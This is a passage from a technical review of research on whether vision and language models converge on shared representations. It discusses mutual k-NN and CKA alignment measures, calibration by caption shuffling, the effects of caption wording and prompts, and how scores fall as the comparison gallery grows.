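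Searching through layers for the best score inflates mutual k-NN too little to matter much. Chance scores on WIT-1024 vary by only about 0.001, so the best of 864 independent chance scores would be about 0.013. A real search amounts to fewer independent tries because neighbouring layers resemble one another, so it cannot produce a score of 0.16 by chance.

CKA is more sensitive to model depth because its chance level differs from layer to layer. A deeper model has more layers, and one of them may have a high chance level.

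### Calibration by shuffling

Instead of deriving a correction for each measure, Gröger and colleagues estimate the chance level from the embeddings themselves:

1. Score every pair of layers with the correct image-text pairing, and keep the maximum, $T_{\text{obs}}$.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each photograph is paired with a random one. Apply the same shuffle to every layer of the language model.
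3. Score every pair of layers again and keep the new maximum.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with fresh shuffles, between 200 and 500 times.
5. Sort the shuffled maxima together with $T_{\text{obs}}$, and take the value 95% of the way up the list as the critical value $c$. With 500 shuffles, it is the 476th of 501 values.
6. Rescale the observed maximum.

For a measure whose highest possible value is 1, the calibrated score is

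$$T_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{T_{\text{obs}}-c}{1-c},\,0\right).$$

Scores at or below the critical value become 0, and perfect agreement stays at 1. If the critical value equaled the chance level in the example of the two related pairs, the wide pair would get (0.85 − 0.80)/0.20 and the narrow pair would get (0.40 − 0.20)/0.80. Both equal 0.25, the true level. In practice, the critical value is a little above the average chance score, so calibrated scores are slightly lower. A mutual k-NN score of 0.16 with a critical value of 0.013 becomes about 0.15.

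Shuffling all layers in the same way breaks the link between the two models but keeps the similarity among each model's own layers. Recomputing the maximum after each shuffle is also necessary, since the inflation from depth remained when Gröger and colleagues calibrated each pair of layers separately and then took the maximum.

The shuffles also give a p-value, which is the share of the 501 values that are at least as high as the observed one. The lowest possible p-value with 500 shuffles is 1/501, or about 0.002.

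### The 204 pairs again

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 12 of the language models and 17 of the vision models from the 2024 paper (204 pairs), using the same WIT-1024 captions and images. For each measure, they calculated how strongly the score correlated with the language models' ranking by skill at predicting text.

| Measure | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|
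| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (DINOv2 only) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual k-NN, 10 neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual k-NN, 100 neighbours | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Procrustes measures how closely one model's vectors fit the other's after the best possible rotation. Like CKA, it is a global measure, meaning it depends on the arrangement of all items at once.

Chance, width and depth therefore don't explain the trend in mutual k-NN, which was the main evidence in the 2024 paper. Most of the trend in CKA is lost, but this weakens Huh and colleagues' case only a little because they had not relied on CKA.

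It's less clear that global agreement stopped growing. Gröger and colleagues say calibrated CKA shows no systematic increase, but the correlation is 0.45. The 204 pairs include only 12 different language models. If we treat those 12 as the independent observations, the approximate 95% range for the correlation is −0.17 to 0.81, which is consistent with either no trend or a strong one.

All 204 pairs scored significantly above chance on both the local and the global measures, most with a p-value of about 0.002. A p-value that low means no shuffle, or almost none, scored as high as the real pairing. It doesn't measure the size of the agreement, since a mutual k-NN score of 0.03 would pass the same test as easily as 0.16.

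### Whether calibration removes too much

Shi and colleagues argue that the CKA trend may have disappeared because of how the calibration treats the maximum score. After shuffling, the maximum tends to come from the pair of layers with the largest effective dimensions, so that pair determines the critical value for the whole comparison, even if another pair has the highest real score.

In an invented example, a small language model's best CKA with a vision model is 0.50, and a large one's is 0.55. The best-matching layers have a chance level of 0.20 in both cases, but another layer has a chance level of 0.30 in the small model and 0.50 in the large one. Calibrating the maximum gives about 0.29 for the small model and 0.10 for the large one. Calibrating only the best-matching layers would give 0.38 and 0.44, which reverses the order. Mutual k-NN avoids this problem because its chance level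 is the same for every layer.

Shi and colleagues tested the idea on four families of language models, measuring the rank correlation between CKA and model size within each family. Calibrating the maximum changed the correlation from 0.89 to −0.02 for BLOOMZ, from 0.88 to 0.18 for OpenLLaMA and from 0.68 to −0.85 for the original LLaMA. In these three families, the highest chance level grew at least as fast as the raw score. In Pythia, the raw score grew faster than the chance level, and the correlation fell only from 0.93 to 0.89. When they instead compared fixed layers, halfway through the network or at the end, calibration did not change the direction of the trend in any family.

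The maximum can't be the whole explanation, however, because calibrating each pair of layers before taking the maximum also reversed the trend for LLaMA. Shi and colleagues had not predicted this. The LLaMA and OpenLLaMA results come from three model sizes each, too few to establish a trend in either direction.

The results for unbiased CKA raise another doubt. This measure has a chance level of zero for every layer, and the formula from Shi and colleagues implies that shuffled scores on 1,024 items typically differ from zero by only about 0.0014. Calibration should therefore hardly affect it, and Shi and colleagues found that calibration changed the trends by at most 0.06. Yet Gröger and colleagues report that the trend fell from 0.65 to −0.01 after calibration. One study measures the trend across all pairs and the other within families, but that doesn't obviously explain so large a gap.

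Gröger and colleagues' before-and-after comparison did not include RSA, a global measure without the width problem. Using chance-corrected RSA, Koepke and colleagues found a clear trend among the 2024 models. This trend and the fixed-layer results make it premature to conclude that only local agreement grew in that generation of models.

The surviving trend in mutual k-NN can depend on how the vectors are prepared. Huh and colleagues truncated extreme values before comparing vectors, and later studies copied this step. When Shi and colleagues skipped it and only scaled the vectors to length one, the correlation between mutual k-NN and model size in the BLOOMZ family went from 0.84 to −0.92 at the middle layer. The CKA trend also reversed. This was one model family at one depth, but calibration by shuffling cannot detect this problem, because the real and shuffled scores are computed from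 vectors prepared in the same way.

### Shared neighbours, different distances

To test whether the models also agree on how close neighbours are, which mutual k-NN ignores, Gröger and colleagues used a version of CKA in which the similarity of two items falls off with distance:

$$k(x,y)=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-y\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how close items must be to contribute to the score. At the smallest bandwidth, 0.1, only very close items contribute. The raw scores there were near 1, but the calibrated scores were about zero, and most pairs of models did not agree significantly more than chance. At larger bandwidths, the models agreed more than chance, though the agreement levelled off or declined slightly among the best language models.

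The result at the smallest bandwidth is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test could miss real agreement. At that bandwidth, the formula gives two unit vectors with a cosine of 0.9 a similarity of about 0.00005. If most entries in the similarity table are that small, the table contains little besides its diagonal.

From these results, Gröger and colleagues proposed the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks trained on different data and for different purposes converge on local neighbourhood relationships, meaning which items are close to each other. They present it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, because two models with the same overall geometry must also have the same neighbours, but models with the same neighbours can differ in everything else. The name refers to Aristotle's treatment of relations in the *Categories*.

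One proposed explanation for the missing agreement on distances is that different training objectives stretch distances differently while keeping neighbours in the same order. Shi and colleagues tested a strong form of this explanation on 136 pairs of vision and language models. They fitted a curve that could stretch or compress one model's distances in any way that kept their order, and checked how much better it matched the other model's distances than a straight line did. The median improvement was at most about 0.1% of the mismatch. The models therefore differ in which distances are longer, not just in how the distances are scaled.

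Gröger and colleagues acknowledge that similarity has no natural scale, so a calibrated score can be evidence of convergence but can't prove it. They also acknowledge that their procedure assumes the items are exchangeable, meaning that if the models were unrelated, any pairing of photographs and captions would be equally likely. Several photographs from the same article could break this assumption. The shuffles would then have to account for this grouping, for example by moving captions only within an article.

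Scores above chance may also reflect only coarse agreement, even though the measure is local. A full shuffle pairs items from unrelated categories, such as churches and fish, so two models can score above it by agreeing on broad categories alone.

### Whether only local structure converges

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that mutual k-NN and CKA differ in two ways. Mutual k-NN is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them, so either difference could explain why the trend disappears under CKA.

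To separate the two, they needed a global measure that ignores distances, and chose the minimum spanning tree. The algorithm starts with all the items unconnected, goes through the pairs from closest to farthest, and joins each pair unless a chain of earlier links already connects them. The resulting tree connects all 1,024 items with 1,023 links. The score is the share of links that the vision model's tree and the language model's tree have in common. It would average $2/n$, or about 0.002, for shuffled pairings.

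This score also rose with model size on the same 204 pairs of models, with the same calibration. It ranked the pairs in almost the same order as mutual k-NN, with a rank correlation of 0.968.

They then made both measures sensitive to distance. Each shared neighbour or link counted in full only if the two models gave it the same length, after scaling each model's distances to a common range. Otherwise it received the weight

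$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log D_{\text{img}}-\log D_{\text{text}}|}{\tau}\right),$$

where $D_{\text{img}}$ and $D_{\text{text}}$ are the two scaled distances and a smaller $\tau$ is stricter. A mismatch of 10% leaves a weight of 0.91 at $\tau=1$, 0.39 at $\tau=0.1$ and almost nothing at $\tau=0.01$. The table shows how much of the original score remained, and the average rank correlation between alignment and language-model size within families.

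| Distance requirement | Score kept, neighbours | Score kept, tree | Correlation with size, neighbours | Correlation with size, tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| $\tau=1$ | 86% | 83% | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| $\tau=0.1$ | 39% | 35% | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| $\tau=0.01$ | 5.8% | 5.5% | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| $\tau=0.0001$ | 0.08% | 0.23% | 0.29 | 0.13 |

The scores had to fall, since a stricter rule gives every mismatch a lower weight. The correlations also fell for both measures, which is more informative because they would not change if every score shrank by the same proportion. You et al. found the same pattern when they replaced distance with cosine similarity, and when they tested 143 pairs of video and language models.

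Their results agree with Gröger and colleagues' finding that models share neighbours more than distances, but the models disagree only moderately about distances. The scores kept at $\tau=1$ and $\tau=0.1$ are close to what a uniform mismatch of 10% to 20% would leave. A mismatch that small is not hard to reach, because distances between high-dimensional vectors often lie within a narrow range, and each score comes from the best-matching layers.

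You and colleagues disagree with the Aristotelian hypothesis about scale. They conclude that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods to global structure, because a spanning tree has to connect the entire collection. But Shi and colleagues show that most of a spanning tree is local. The tree must include every item's link to its nearest neighbour, because no shorter link could have connected that item to anything first. These links made up about 85% of each tree and about 88% of the links that vision and language models shared. The tree score therefore mostly measures the same thing as mutual k-NN with a single neighbour, which would explain why the two measures rank the model pairs so similarly.

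The remaining links join separate clusters of neighbours and would be better evidence of global structure. Vision and language models shared more of these links than expected by chance in 93% of pairs at the middle layer and in all pairs at the last layer. It is unclear whether this sharing grows with model size. In the BLOOMZ family, the correlation between sharing and model size at the last layer was 0.57, with a p-value of 0.23 after correction for multiple tests.

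## How captions and prompts change the score

Even after correction for chance, the score depends on how the captions are worded. If researchers rewrite the captions but keep the same models and photographs, the caption neighbours change, and so does the score.

The text affects the score even for models trained to match images with captions. Herbst and colleagues compared the image vectors of one such model, SigLIP 2, which is trained on image-text pairs like CLIP, with its own text vectors. The mutual k-NN score was 0.079 on WIT-1024 and 0.285 on COCO, which contains everyday photographs with human-written descriptions. The photographs also differ between the two collections, so a cleaner test keeps the photographs the same and changes only the text.

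### Shortening the captions

Huh and colleagues ran a first version of that test on Densely Captioned Images, a set of photographs with long descriptions. They had the language model LLaMA3-8B-Instruct summarize each description at several lengths, keeping as much of the important visual information as each length allowed. Longer captions gave higher alignment scores, averaged over all their vision and language models. A summary can leave out details but shouldn't add any, so the result fits their prediction that the shared information limits how high alignment can rise.

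Herbst and colleagues used Qwen3-8B to shorten DOCCI's long, human-written captions to roughly 75, 50, 25 and 10% of their length. They instructed it to drop visual details instead of packing the same details into fewer words. Scores fell as the captions got shorter, but the ranking of the model pairs barely changed. At every length, for example, DINOv2 and DINOv3 paired with a good text embedding model scored higher than CLIP or SigLIP 2. Caption detail is therefore a bigger problem when comparing scores from two papers than when comparing models within one paper.

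Even the shortest DOCCI captions are quite descriptive. In the example that Herbst and colleagues print, the original caption describes a stuffed bear on a floor in 177 words. The version labelled 10% has 35 words, which is closer to 20%, and still mentions the bear's colour, its blue hat, its red bow and the dresser behind it. A Wikipedia caption such as "Town hall" has no such detail. The correlation between MMLU and alignment therefore held when captions lost length and secondary detail, but it was not tested on captions as sparse as many of those in WIT.

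### Where longer captions stop helping

More complete captions raise alignment scores only up to a point, which suggests that missing description is not the only obstacle. Koepke and colleagues compared DINOv2-base with 12 language models on ImageNet photographs, using captions of up to 500 words written by Gemini. They measured alignment using RSA and CKA with a correction for chance. Scores rose at first and levelled off at 100 to 250 words. Agreement on the order of images within one ImageNet category levelled off at about 100 words. Pairs of language models agreed strongly with each other at every length, so the same-modality ceiling did not stop the rise.

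Vision and language models aligned more closely on the WIT-1024 photographs as new captions generated by Gemini grew longer. RSA rose from 0.48 to 0.64 and CKA from 0.66 to 0.82, with little gain after about 250 words. Alignment was lower with the original Wikipedia captions than with even the shortest Gemini captions.

Comparing language models with each other on the same captions helps show whether a low score comes from thin captions or a poor model. RSA between pairs of language models was between 0.92 and 0.99 on the Gemini captions, but fell to 0.75 on the original captions for a pair from different families. Those models could evidently agree when given better captions, so the original captions caused the drop. Gröger and colleagues used the original captions in their calibrated tests, and Koepke and colleagues point out that this limited the agreement they could find before any correction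 for chance. The new captions raise the scores, but this doesn't show whether better language models align more.

Rewriting captions with Gemini changes more than the amount of detail. It also removes differences between Wikipedia editors, because Gemini writes all the captions in a similar style. Gemini was also trained on images, so its descriptions reflect what such a model picks out in a photograph. Neither change can fully explain the difference in scores, because shortening human-written descriptions lowered the scores too.

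Koepke and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to vision and language models arranging fine detail differently, though both represent it. The plateau supports this, but their comparison reduces each caption to a single vector, and averaging over 500 words may blur the details that would match the photograph. The strong agreement between language models shows that the averages are stable, but stable averages could still give little weight to colour or pose. Comparing individual phrases with individual image patches would show whether the plateau comes from the models or from the averaging.

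### Several captions for one picture

A photograph has many accurate captions, and each leaves something out. Researchers can average the vectors of several captions into one, or treat each caption as a separate item. This choice can raise or lower the score.

*Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* tests averaging with alignment measured by prediction, not by shared neighbours. The researchers fitted a linear map by ridge regression. With one model's vectors as the rows of $X$ and the other's as the rows of $Y$, the fitted matrix is

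$$\hat W=\arg\min_W\;\lVert XW-Y\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert W\rVert^2.$$

The second term penalizes large entries in the matrix, which makes the training items harder to memorize. The researchers used 1,000 COCO photographs and fitted the matrix on four fifths of them. On the remaining fifth, they correlated the predicted and actual values for each entry of the vector. The score is the average correlation over all entries and all five splits.

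COCO has five human captions per photograph, and the researchers used Gemini to paraphrase them into ten more. Predictions of the text vector from the image improved as they averaged more captions, up to about ten. They also used Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to make pictures from the captions. Averaging those pictures improved predictions of the image vector from the text, up to about seven pictures. When they shuffled the pairs, scores stayed near zero however many vectors they averaged, so averaging doesn't create a match by itself.

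Averaging could help because different captions mention different things, or because it cancels differences in wording. A simple calculation shows how much cancellation alone could do. Suppose the photograph determines a part of the text vector with variance $s$, and the choice of words adds independent variation with variance $v$. With $m$ captions averaged, the best possible correlation is

$$r_{\max}=\sqrt{\frac{s}{s+v/m}}.$$

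In an invented example where wording contributes three times as much variance as the photograph, the limit is 0.50 with one caption, 0.79 with five, 0.88 with ten and 0.91 with fifteen. The measured curve flattened in much the same way. The paraphrases had to keep the meaning of the human captions, so they could add little new information about the picture. The gain beyond five captions therefore more likely came from averaging out differences in wording. Averaging also helped when the researchers kept only the nouns or scrambled the word order.

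As with averaging, changes to the text or images usually mattered most when the changed side was the target of the prediction. In the main experiments, keeping only nouns or scrambling the words lowered the score only when text was the target, and scrambling lowered it most. Deleting the foreground or background of the photographs lowered the score more when the image was the target.

The researchers interpret these asymmetries as a sign that vision and language organize meaning in complementary ways, but the scoring method offers a simpler explanation. The score averages over every entry of the target vector, including entries that no input could predict, while the fitted map can ignore unhelpful entries of its input. Noise in the target should therefore matter more than noise in the input. For BLOOM and OpenLLaMA, scrambled captions predicted image vectors about as well as intact sentences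 did, so a list of the right words was enough. For the Qwen, Phi-3 and SmolLM models, however, every change to the captions lowered the score in both directions.

Treating extra captions as separate items instead lowers mutual k-NN. Koepke and colleagues used a collection with 11 generated captions for each photograph. As they added captions to the gallery, the score with ten neighbours fell from 0.110 to 0.008. With all 11 in the gallery, a caption's ten nearest neighbours are likely to be the other captions of its own photograph. The photograph doesn't count as its own neighbour, so its ten neighbours are all other photographs and nothing matches. On the same vectors, CKA stayed between 0.47 and 0.50 and RSA between 0.37 and 0.40, so the fall in mutual k-NN reflects how the gallery was filled rather than weaker agreement between the models.

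### Whether the score follows human preferences

A useful measure should give higher scores to captions and images that match better. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* tests this with Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of people's choices between two images generated from the same prompt. The researchers sampled 1,000 choices and ran the regression separately on the preferred and the rejected images. The preferred images scored higher in both directions, consistently across eight pairs of models.

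The researchers conclude that the models capture fine distinctions as people do. But the experiment compares two groups of 1,000 images, so it doesn't show that the models would pick the preferred image in any particular case. People may also prefer an image because it is better drawn. A vision encoder trained on photographs could represent a well-drawn image more reliably, which would make the image's vector easier to predict even if both images matched the prompt equally well. Asking people only which image fits the prompt better would remove this problem.

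The corresponding test for captions used CLIP's similarity score, a common stand-in for human ratings, instead of human judges. The researchers ranked COCO captions by this score and found higher alignment for the higher-ranked captions. This shows agreement with a model trained on image-text pairs, which is weaker evidence about people than agreement with human ratings would be.

### Asking a model to see or hear

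The experiments so far change the text that researchers supply. In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) instead had the language model extend the text. They gave text-only Qwen3 models a caption and either told them to imagine seeing it, told them to imagine hearing it, or used a neutral prompt. The model then continued the text, usually for 128 tokens.

Their embedding is the average over all $L$ layers and the $T$ tokens of the continuation:

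$$z=\frac{1}{LT}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{i=1}^{T}h_i^{(\ell)}.$$

Here $h_i^{(\ell)}$ is the vector at layer $\ell$ for the $i$-th new token. They used mutual k-NN to compare these embeddings with those of DINOv2-base on WIT-1024. They also used it to compare them with those of BEATs, an encoder trained only on sounds, on 975 captioned sound clips.

When Qwen3-32B, the largest model, wrote a continuation under the neutral prompt, it already aligned better with DINOv2 than it did with the usual single pass over the caption. The instruction to see raised alignment with DINOv2 further and lowered alignment with BEATs, and the instruction to hear did the reverse. The table lists the main variations.

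| What changed | Alignment with DINOv2 |
|---|---|
| Instruction to see, but no continuation | Lower than without the instruction |
| "Describe" in place of "imagine" | Can be higher |
| "They imagined seeing" in place of an instruction | Much lower |
| Visual and other sensory words rewritten neutrally | Lower |
| Continuation about sights rewritten as sounds | Lower, with higher alignment to audio |
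| Ten random visual words added to the caption | Lower |

Longer continuations raised scores up to 256 tokens, but scores could fall again by 512 as the text drifted from the caption. At 32 or 64 tokens, the models had often done little more than restate the instruction. At 256 tokens, either instruction beat the neutral prompt with both encoders, even when it named the wrong sense. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because many sounds, such as barking, have visible sources. The pattern repeated with Llama 3 and Phi-4 models, and with other vision encoders.

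Larger Qwen3 models aligned better with both encoders under the matching instruction, and their "see" and "hear" embeddings became easier to tell apart. Wang and colleagues drew a line between the averages of the two groups and checked how often a random "see" embedding lay further towards the "see" end than a random "hear" embedding. On WIT-1024, this happened 92% of the time for the 4-billion-parameter model and 97% for the 32-billion one. They appear to have used the same embeddings to draw the line and to test it, which can inflate the scores of models with longer vectors, so the comparison needs to be repeated on captions not used to draw the line. Text about sights also uses different words from text about sounds, so counting how often each word appears might be enough to separate them.

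### Added description or stored structure

The evidence suggests that the score is higher because the model writes a description, and descriptions align better with photographs than bare captions do. A less supported explanation is that the instruction brings out a visual arrangement already present in the model's representation of the caption.

In these language models, a token's vector depends only on the tokens before it. Writing a continuation can't change the caption's vectors, so the whole gain must come from the new tokens. The instruction to see comes before the caption and changes its vectors, but it lowered alignment when the model wrote no continuation. "Describe" also worked at least as well as "imagine" in some tests, so the gain doesn't depend on asking the model to imagine.

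Two of the controls are less informative than they look. Random visual words lowered the score, so visual vocabulary alone doesn't help, but an accurate description would help under either explanation. The rewriting that removed sensory words also removed other content. In one printed example about baseball, a catcher with a helmet, chest protector and knee pads became "another individual" in "protective equipment". The score may have dropped because the text no longer identified the things in the picture.

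One WIT caption covers a beetle's smell, its range and a village that people evacuated because of it. When told to imagine seeing the beetle, the model wrote about a hard shell and a dark colour, and the nearest captions became mostly those of insects and spiders. The model had no access to the photograph, so it could add only what it had learned about beetles in general. The higher score is therefore evidence that the model has learned about appearance, but it doesn't show that the caption's own vector has the same position as the photograph's. The instruction to imagine seeing something can also lead the model to the wrong subject. For "MOLA map of Suess", the neutral continuation correctly identified a laser instrument that mapped Mars, but the instruction to see led to text about Narnia and Dr. Seuss, and the caption lost neighbours it had shared with the photograph.

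Wang and colleagues also tested whether the instruction helps with questions about pictures. A small vision-language model captioned the images of MME, a set of yes-or-no questions, and Qwen3-14B answered from the captions alone. With the instruction, accuracy on 2,334 questions rose from 64.78% to 67.14%, or about 55 more correct answers. Accuracy did not improve on questions that needed calculation or translation.

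Besides the mention of seeing, the two prompts differed in how much freedom they gave the model to go beyond the caption. The neutral prompt had instructions to answer "by using the CAPTION", while the other had instructions to imagine what the caption looks like, which allows more outside knowledge. In the printed example, the caption describes skaters on a frozen river, and the question is whether the artwork is a painting. Under the neutral prompt, the model answered no because the caption didn't mention a painting. Under the other prompt, it drew on art history, recalling a Dutch painter of winter scenes, and answered yes. A prompt that allowed outside knowledge without mentioning sight might have worked as well.

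To help settle the question, researchers could have one model write the descriptions and a second embed them in a single pass, without the instruction. If the score rose as much as before, the words alone would account for the gain. Researchers could also place the same description after the "see" instruction and after the neutral one. Any difference in score would come from the model's internal state, because the description would be identical. Pairing a large model that writes with a small model that embeds, and the reverse, would show whether larger models score higher because they write better descriptions or because they represent the same description more visually.

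## How large the alignment is in absolute terms

The best alignment score in the 2024 paper was 0.16. Huh and colleagues left open whether this was strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment with major differences still to be explained.

It amounts to 1.6 shared neighbours in ten, about 16 times the chance level, and correcting for chance lowers it only to about 0.15.

Two models can score 0.16 without agreeing in much detail. Suppose they sorted the 1,024 items into the same 16 groups of 64, by topics such as churches, birds and maps, and then each picked 10 neighbours for every item at random from its group. Each item would have 63 possible neighbours, so the models would share 10/63 of their picks on average, for a score of 0.159. Real models don't work this way, but the example shows that agreement on broad topics alone could produce a score of 0.16.

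The average can also hide large differences between items. If the models shared six neighbours in ten for a quarter of the items and only the chance number for the rest, the score would again be about 0.16. Such a split is plausible because Wikipedia captions vary widely in how well they describe the picture. Distinguishing it from weak agreement on all items would require the scores of individual items.

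### What other pairs of models score

Herbst and colleagues compared vision-language pairs with several other kinds of pair, using the same measure and ten neighbours among 1,024 items.

The baseline at the lower end uses randomly initialized networks, which have the usual architecture but no training. Even an untrained network tends to give similar vectors to similar inputs, such as two captions with many words in common or two photographs with the same colours. Random networks could therefore agree slightly more than chance, which makes them a different baseline from shuffled captions. Comparing them with trained networks shows what training adds.

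Two models of the same kind score higher than a vision model paired with a language model. On WIT-1024, two vision models reached 0.538. Two language models, Qwen3-8B and NV-Embed-v2, reached about 0.5 at many pairs of layers. NV-Embed-v2 is a text-embedding model, further trained to give texts with similar meanings similar vectors. The 0.143 between DINOv3 and Qwen3-8B is a little over a quarter of these scores, and the 0.16 from 2024 would be about 30%.

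In between are models trained on images and text together. The table compares each model's image vectors with its own text vectors.

| Model trained on images and text | WIT-1024 | COCO | DOCCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2 | 0.079 | 0.285 | 0.258 |
| CLIP | 0.199 | 0.317 | 0.292 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B | 0.218 | 0.407 | 0.445 |

These scores come from the final layer, where training brings images and text together. Choosing the best pair of layers instead of the final layer raised the scores by at most 0.016.

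On Wikipedia captions, a score of 0.16 is twice SigLIP 2's and not far below CLIP's. Both of those models were trained to match images with text and still score 0.2 or less, so much of the gap between 0.16 and 1 probably comes from the captions and the strictness of the measure.

The scores were higher on COCO and DOCCI, whose captions describe what is visible. DINOv2 and DINOv3 scored above 0.3 with NV-Embed-v2 and with another text-embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which was higher than CLIP and SigLIP 2 but lower than Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B. Pairs of models from the same modality scored about 0.5, so the vision-language pairs reached at least 60% of the same-modality ceiling, compared with less than 30% for DINOv3 and Qwen3-8B on WIT-1024. The two figures come from different language models as well as different captions, so the improvement can't be attributed to the captions alone. On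 DOCCI, the kinds of pair ranked in the same order whether Herbst and colleagues counted 1, 5, 10 or 100 neighbours.

The answer to the 2024 question therefore depends on what the score is compared with. A score of 0.16 is far above chance and fairly high for Wikipedia captions, but two vision models given the same photographs share more than three times as many neighbours.

### Why CLIP can score lower and still retrieve well

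Two models trained separately can score higher on mutual k-NN than CLIP, even though CLIP learned to match images with text. Mutual k-NN compares images with images and captions with captions. CLIP is mainly used for retrieval, which instead compares images directly with captions to find the right caption for an image or the right image for a caption.

The difference is easier to see if we split each vector into a part that the image and caption share and a part that only one of them has. Let $s_i$ be the shared part for item $i$, $v_i$ the part found only in the image and $l_i$ the part found only in the caption:

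$$u_i=(s_i,\,v_i,\,0),\qquad t_i=(s_i,\,0,\,l_i).$$

Here $u_i$ is the image vector and $t_i$ is the caption vector. The inner products are then

$$u_i\cdot t_j=s_i\cdot s_j,\qquad u_i\cdot u_j=s_i\cdot s_j+v_i\cdot v_j,\qquad t_i\cdot t_j=s_i\cdot s_j+l_i\cdot l_j.$$

Retrieval uses the first product, which no longer contains the separate parts. Mutual k-NN uses the other two products, which still contain them, so the separate parts can change which items are nearest.

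An item can have a mutual k-NN score of zero even when retrieval is perfect. Suppose that what each photograph has in common with its caption is completely different for three items, A, B and C, so retrieval always finds the right caption. Photographs A and B are both black and white, and captions A and C have similar wording. Photograph A is then nearest to photograph B, while caption A is nearest to caption C, so item A scores zero when only one neighbour is counted.

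CLIP is trained to give an image and its caption similar representations. The training of DINOv2 and of text-embedding models instead relies on comparisons within one kind of input, which mutual k-NN also measures. This explanation follows from how the measure and the training work, but Herbst and colleagues did not test it. Their results show that a model can have both good retrieval and high neighbour agreement, since Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B performs very well on retrieval benchmarks and has the highest scores in the table.

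DINOv2 and Qwen3-Embedding-8B have higher neighbour agreement, but they can't retrieve anything from each other as they stand because their vectors don't share a coordinate system. If we rotated only CLIP's text vectors, every neighbour list would stay the same but retrieval would fail.

CLIP also had a disadvantage on long captions. Its text encoder accepts only 77 tokens, and SigLIP 2's accepts only 64, so Herbst and colleagues split longer captions into pieces and averaged the results. This disadvantage can't explain the whole difference, because the separately trained models also scored higher on COCO's short captions and on the shortest DOCCI captions.

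### What happens in a larger gallery

All of these scores depend on a gallery of about a thousand items. Koepke and colleagues kept the 1,024 Wikipedia items as queries and searched for their neighbours in galleries of up to 1 million items from WIT and 15 million from LAION, a collection of captioned web images. They first removed near-identical images and repeated captions because these would have been easy matches.

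| Gallery | Score with ten neighbours | Score with one neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 items | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million items | 0.008 | 0.001 |

These scores are for DINOv2-base and OpenLLaMA-3B. In the largest gallery, a score of 0.001 means that the two models had the same nearest neighbour for about one query in a thousand. There were few matches in the galleries of 1 million and 15 million items, and most were near-duplicates that the filtering had not removed.

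Each model's nearest neighbours were closer in the larger gallery, but the two models did not have the same neighbours. Going from 1,024 to 1 million items raised the average similarity between a query and its nearest neighbour from 0.80 to 0.91 in DINOv2 and from 0.50 to 0.76 in OpenLLaMA.

The score stayed fairly stable as the gallery grew when the number of neighbours ($k$) was kept at 1% of the gallery size. Herbst and colleagues found the same in smaller galleries, using one neighbour among 102 items, five among 512 and ten among 1,024. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) warns that mutual k-NN values are hard to compare directly when the gallery size and $k$ change.

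Koepke and colleagues attribute the stable score at 1% to broad agreement on categories, of the kind any two models might learn from overlapping internet data. The example of random choices within shared groups can show whether broad categories are enough. A score of 0.135 among 1,024 items corresponds to about 14 groups. If the models shared only those 14 groups, each group would contain more than a million of the 15 million items, and the score with ten neighbours would be about 0.00001. The measured score is over 800 times higher and corresponds to about 12,000 groups of 1,250 items each.

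The near-duplicates inflate the second figure, perhaps by a lot, so 12,000 is an upper estimate. Even so, each tenfold increase in gallery size only roughly halved the score on average, whereas agreement on a few broad, fixed categories alone would have divided it by ten.

### Whether noise could cause the drop

Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models organize fine detail differently. The drop in shared neighbours as the gallery grows doesn't prove this on its own, because two noisy copies of the same arrangement would also show a drop.

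Suppose two surveyors measure the positions of pebbles along a ten-kilometre road, each with independent errors of about a metre. With 200 pebbles, the average gap is 50 metres, so the surveyors will usually agree on which pebble is nearest to a given one. With 100,000 pebbles, the average gap is 10 centimetres, much smaller than their errors, so they will rarely agree. But if they each list the nearest 1% of pebbles, the list covers about 100 metres of road in both cases, so errors of a metre make little difference.

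Noisy copies therefore reproduce both the drop with ten neighbours and the stable score with 1%. Koepke and colleagues needed to compare models of the same kind to rule out noisy copies as the explanation.

OpenLLaMA-3B and OpenLLaMA-13B gave the same single nearest neighbour for 59 to 62% of queries at every gallery size. DINOv2-base and DINOv2-giant did so for 35 to 45%. The models in each pair come from the same family and share a training recipe, which favours agreement, so Koepke and colleagues also compared DINOv2-base with CLIP's image encoder. That pair agreed less often, but its score was still much more stable than the vision-language score. As the gallery grew to 1 million items, same-modality scores fell by at most half, while the vision-language score with one neighbour fell to about a fiftieth of its initial value.

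Something that models of the same kind have in common must have caused the drop. If random errors in individual models had caused it, two language models would have lost their shared neighbours too, since each would have its own errors.

This does not rule out noise in the inputs. Both language models read the same caption, so an editor's choice of words affects both in the same way. A photographer's choice of angle likewise affects both vision models. In the pebble example, two surveyors who copied their positions from the same inaccurate map would agree with each other in any gallery, but disagree with a surveyor who used a different map.

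Koepke and colleagues partly addressed this by having Gemini write new captions, averaging 478 words, for the million WIT photographs. The new captions raised the scores, but scores still fell as the gallery grew, so brief or careless captions aren't the main cause. The drop also remained when they chose the best pair of layers separately for each gallery size, and when they tried larger models, other language-model families and other vision encoders, including CLIP's.

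But even a long caption is only one of many possible descriptions. A stronger control would give one language model two independently written captions for each photograph and measure how quickly the two sets' neighbours diverge as the gallery grows. If they diverged as quickly as the neighbours of images and captions do, the choice of words could account for the drop. Much slower divergence would be better evidence for a difference between vision and language.

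### Several images for one caption

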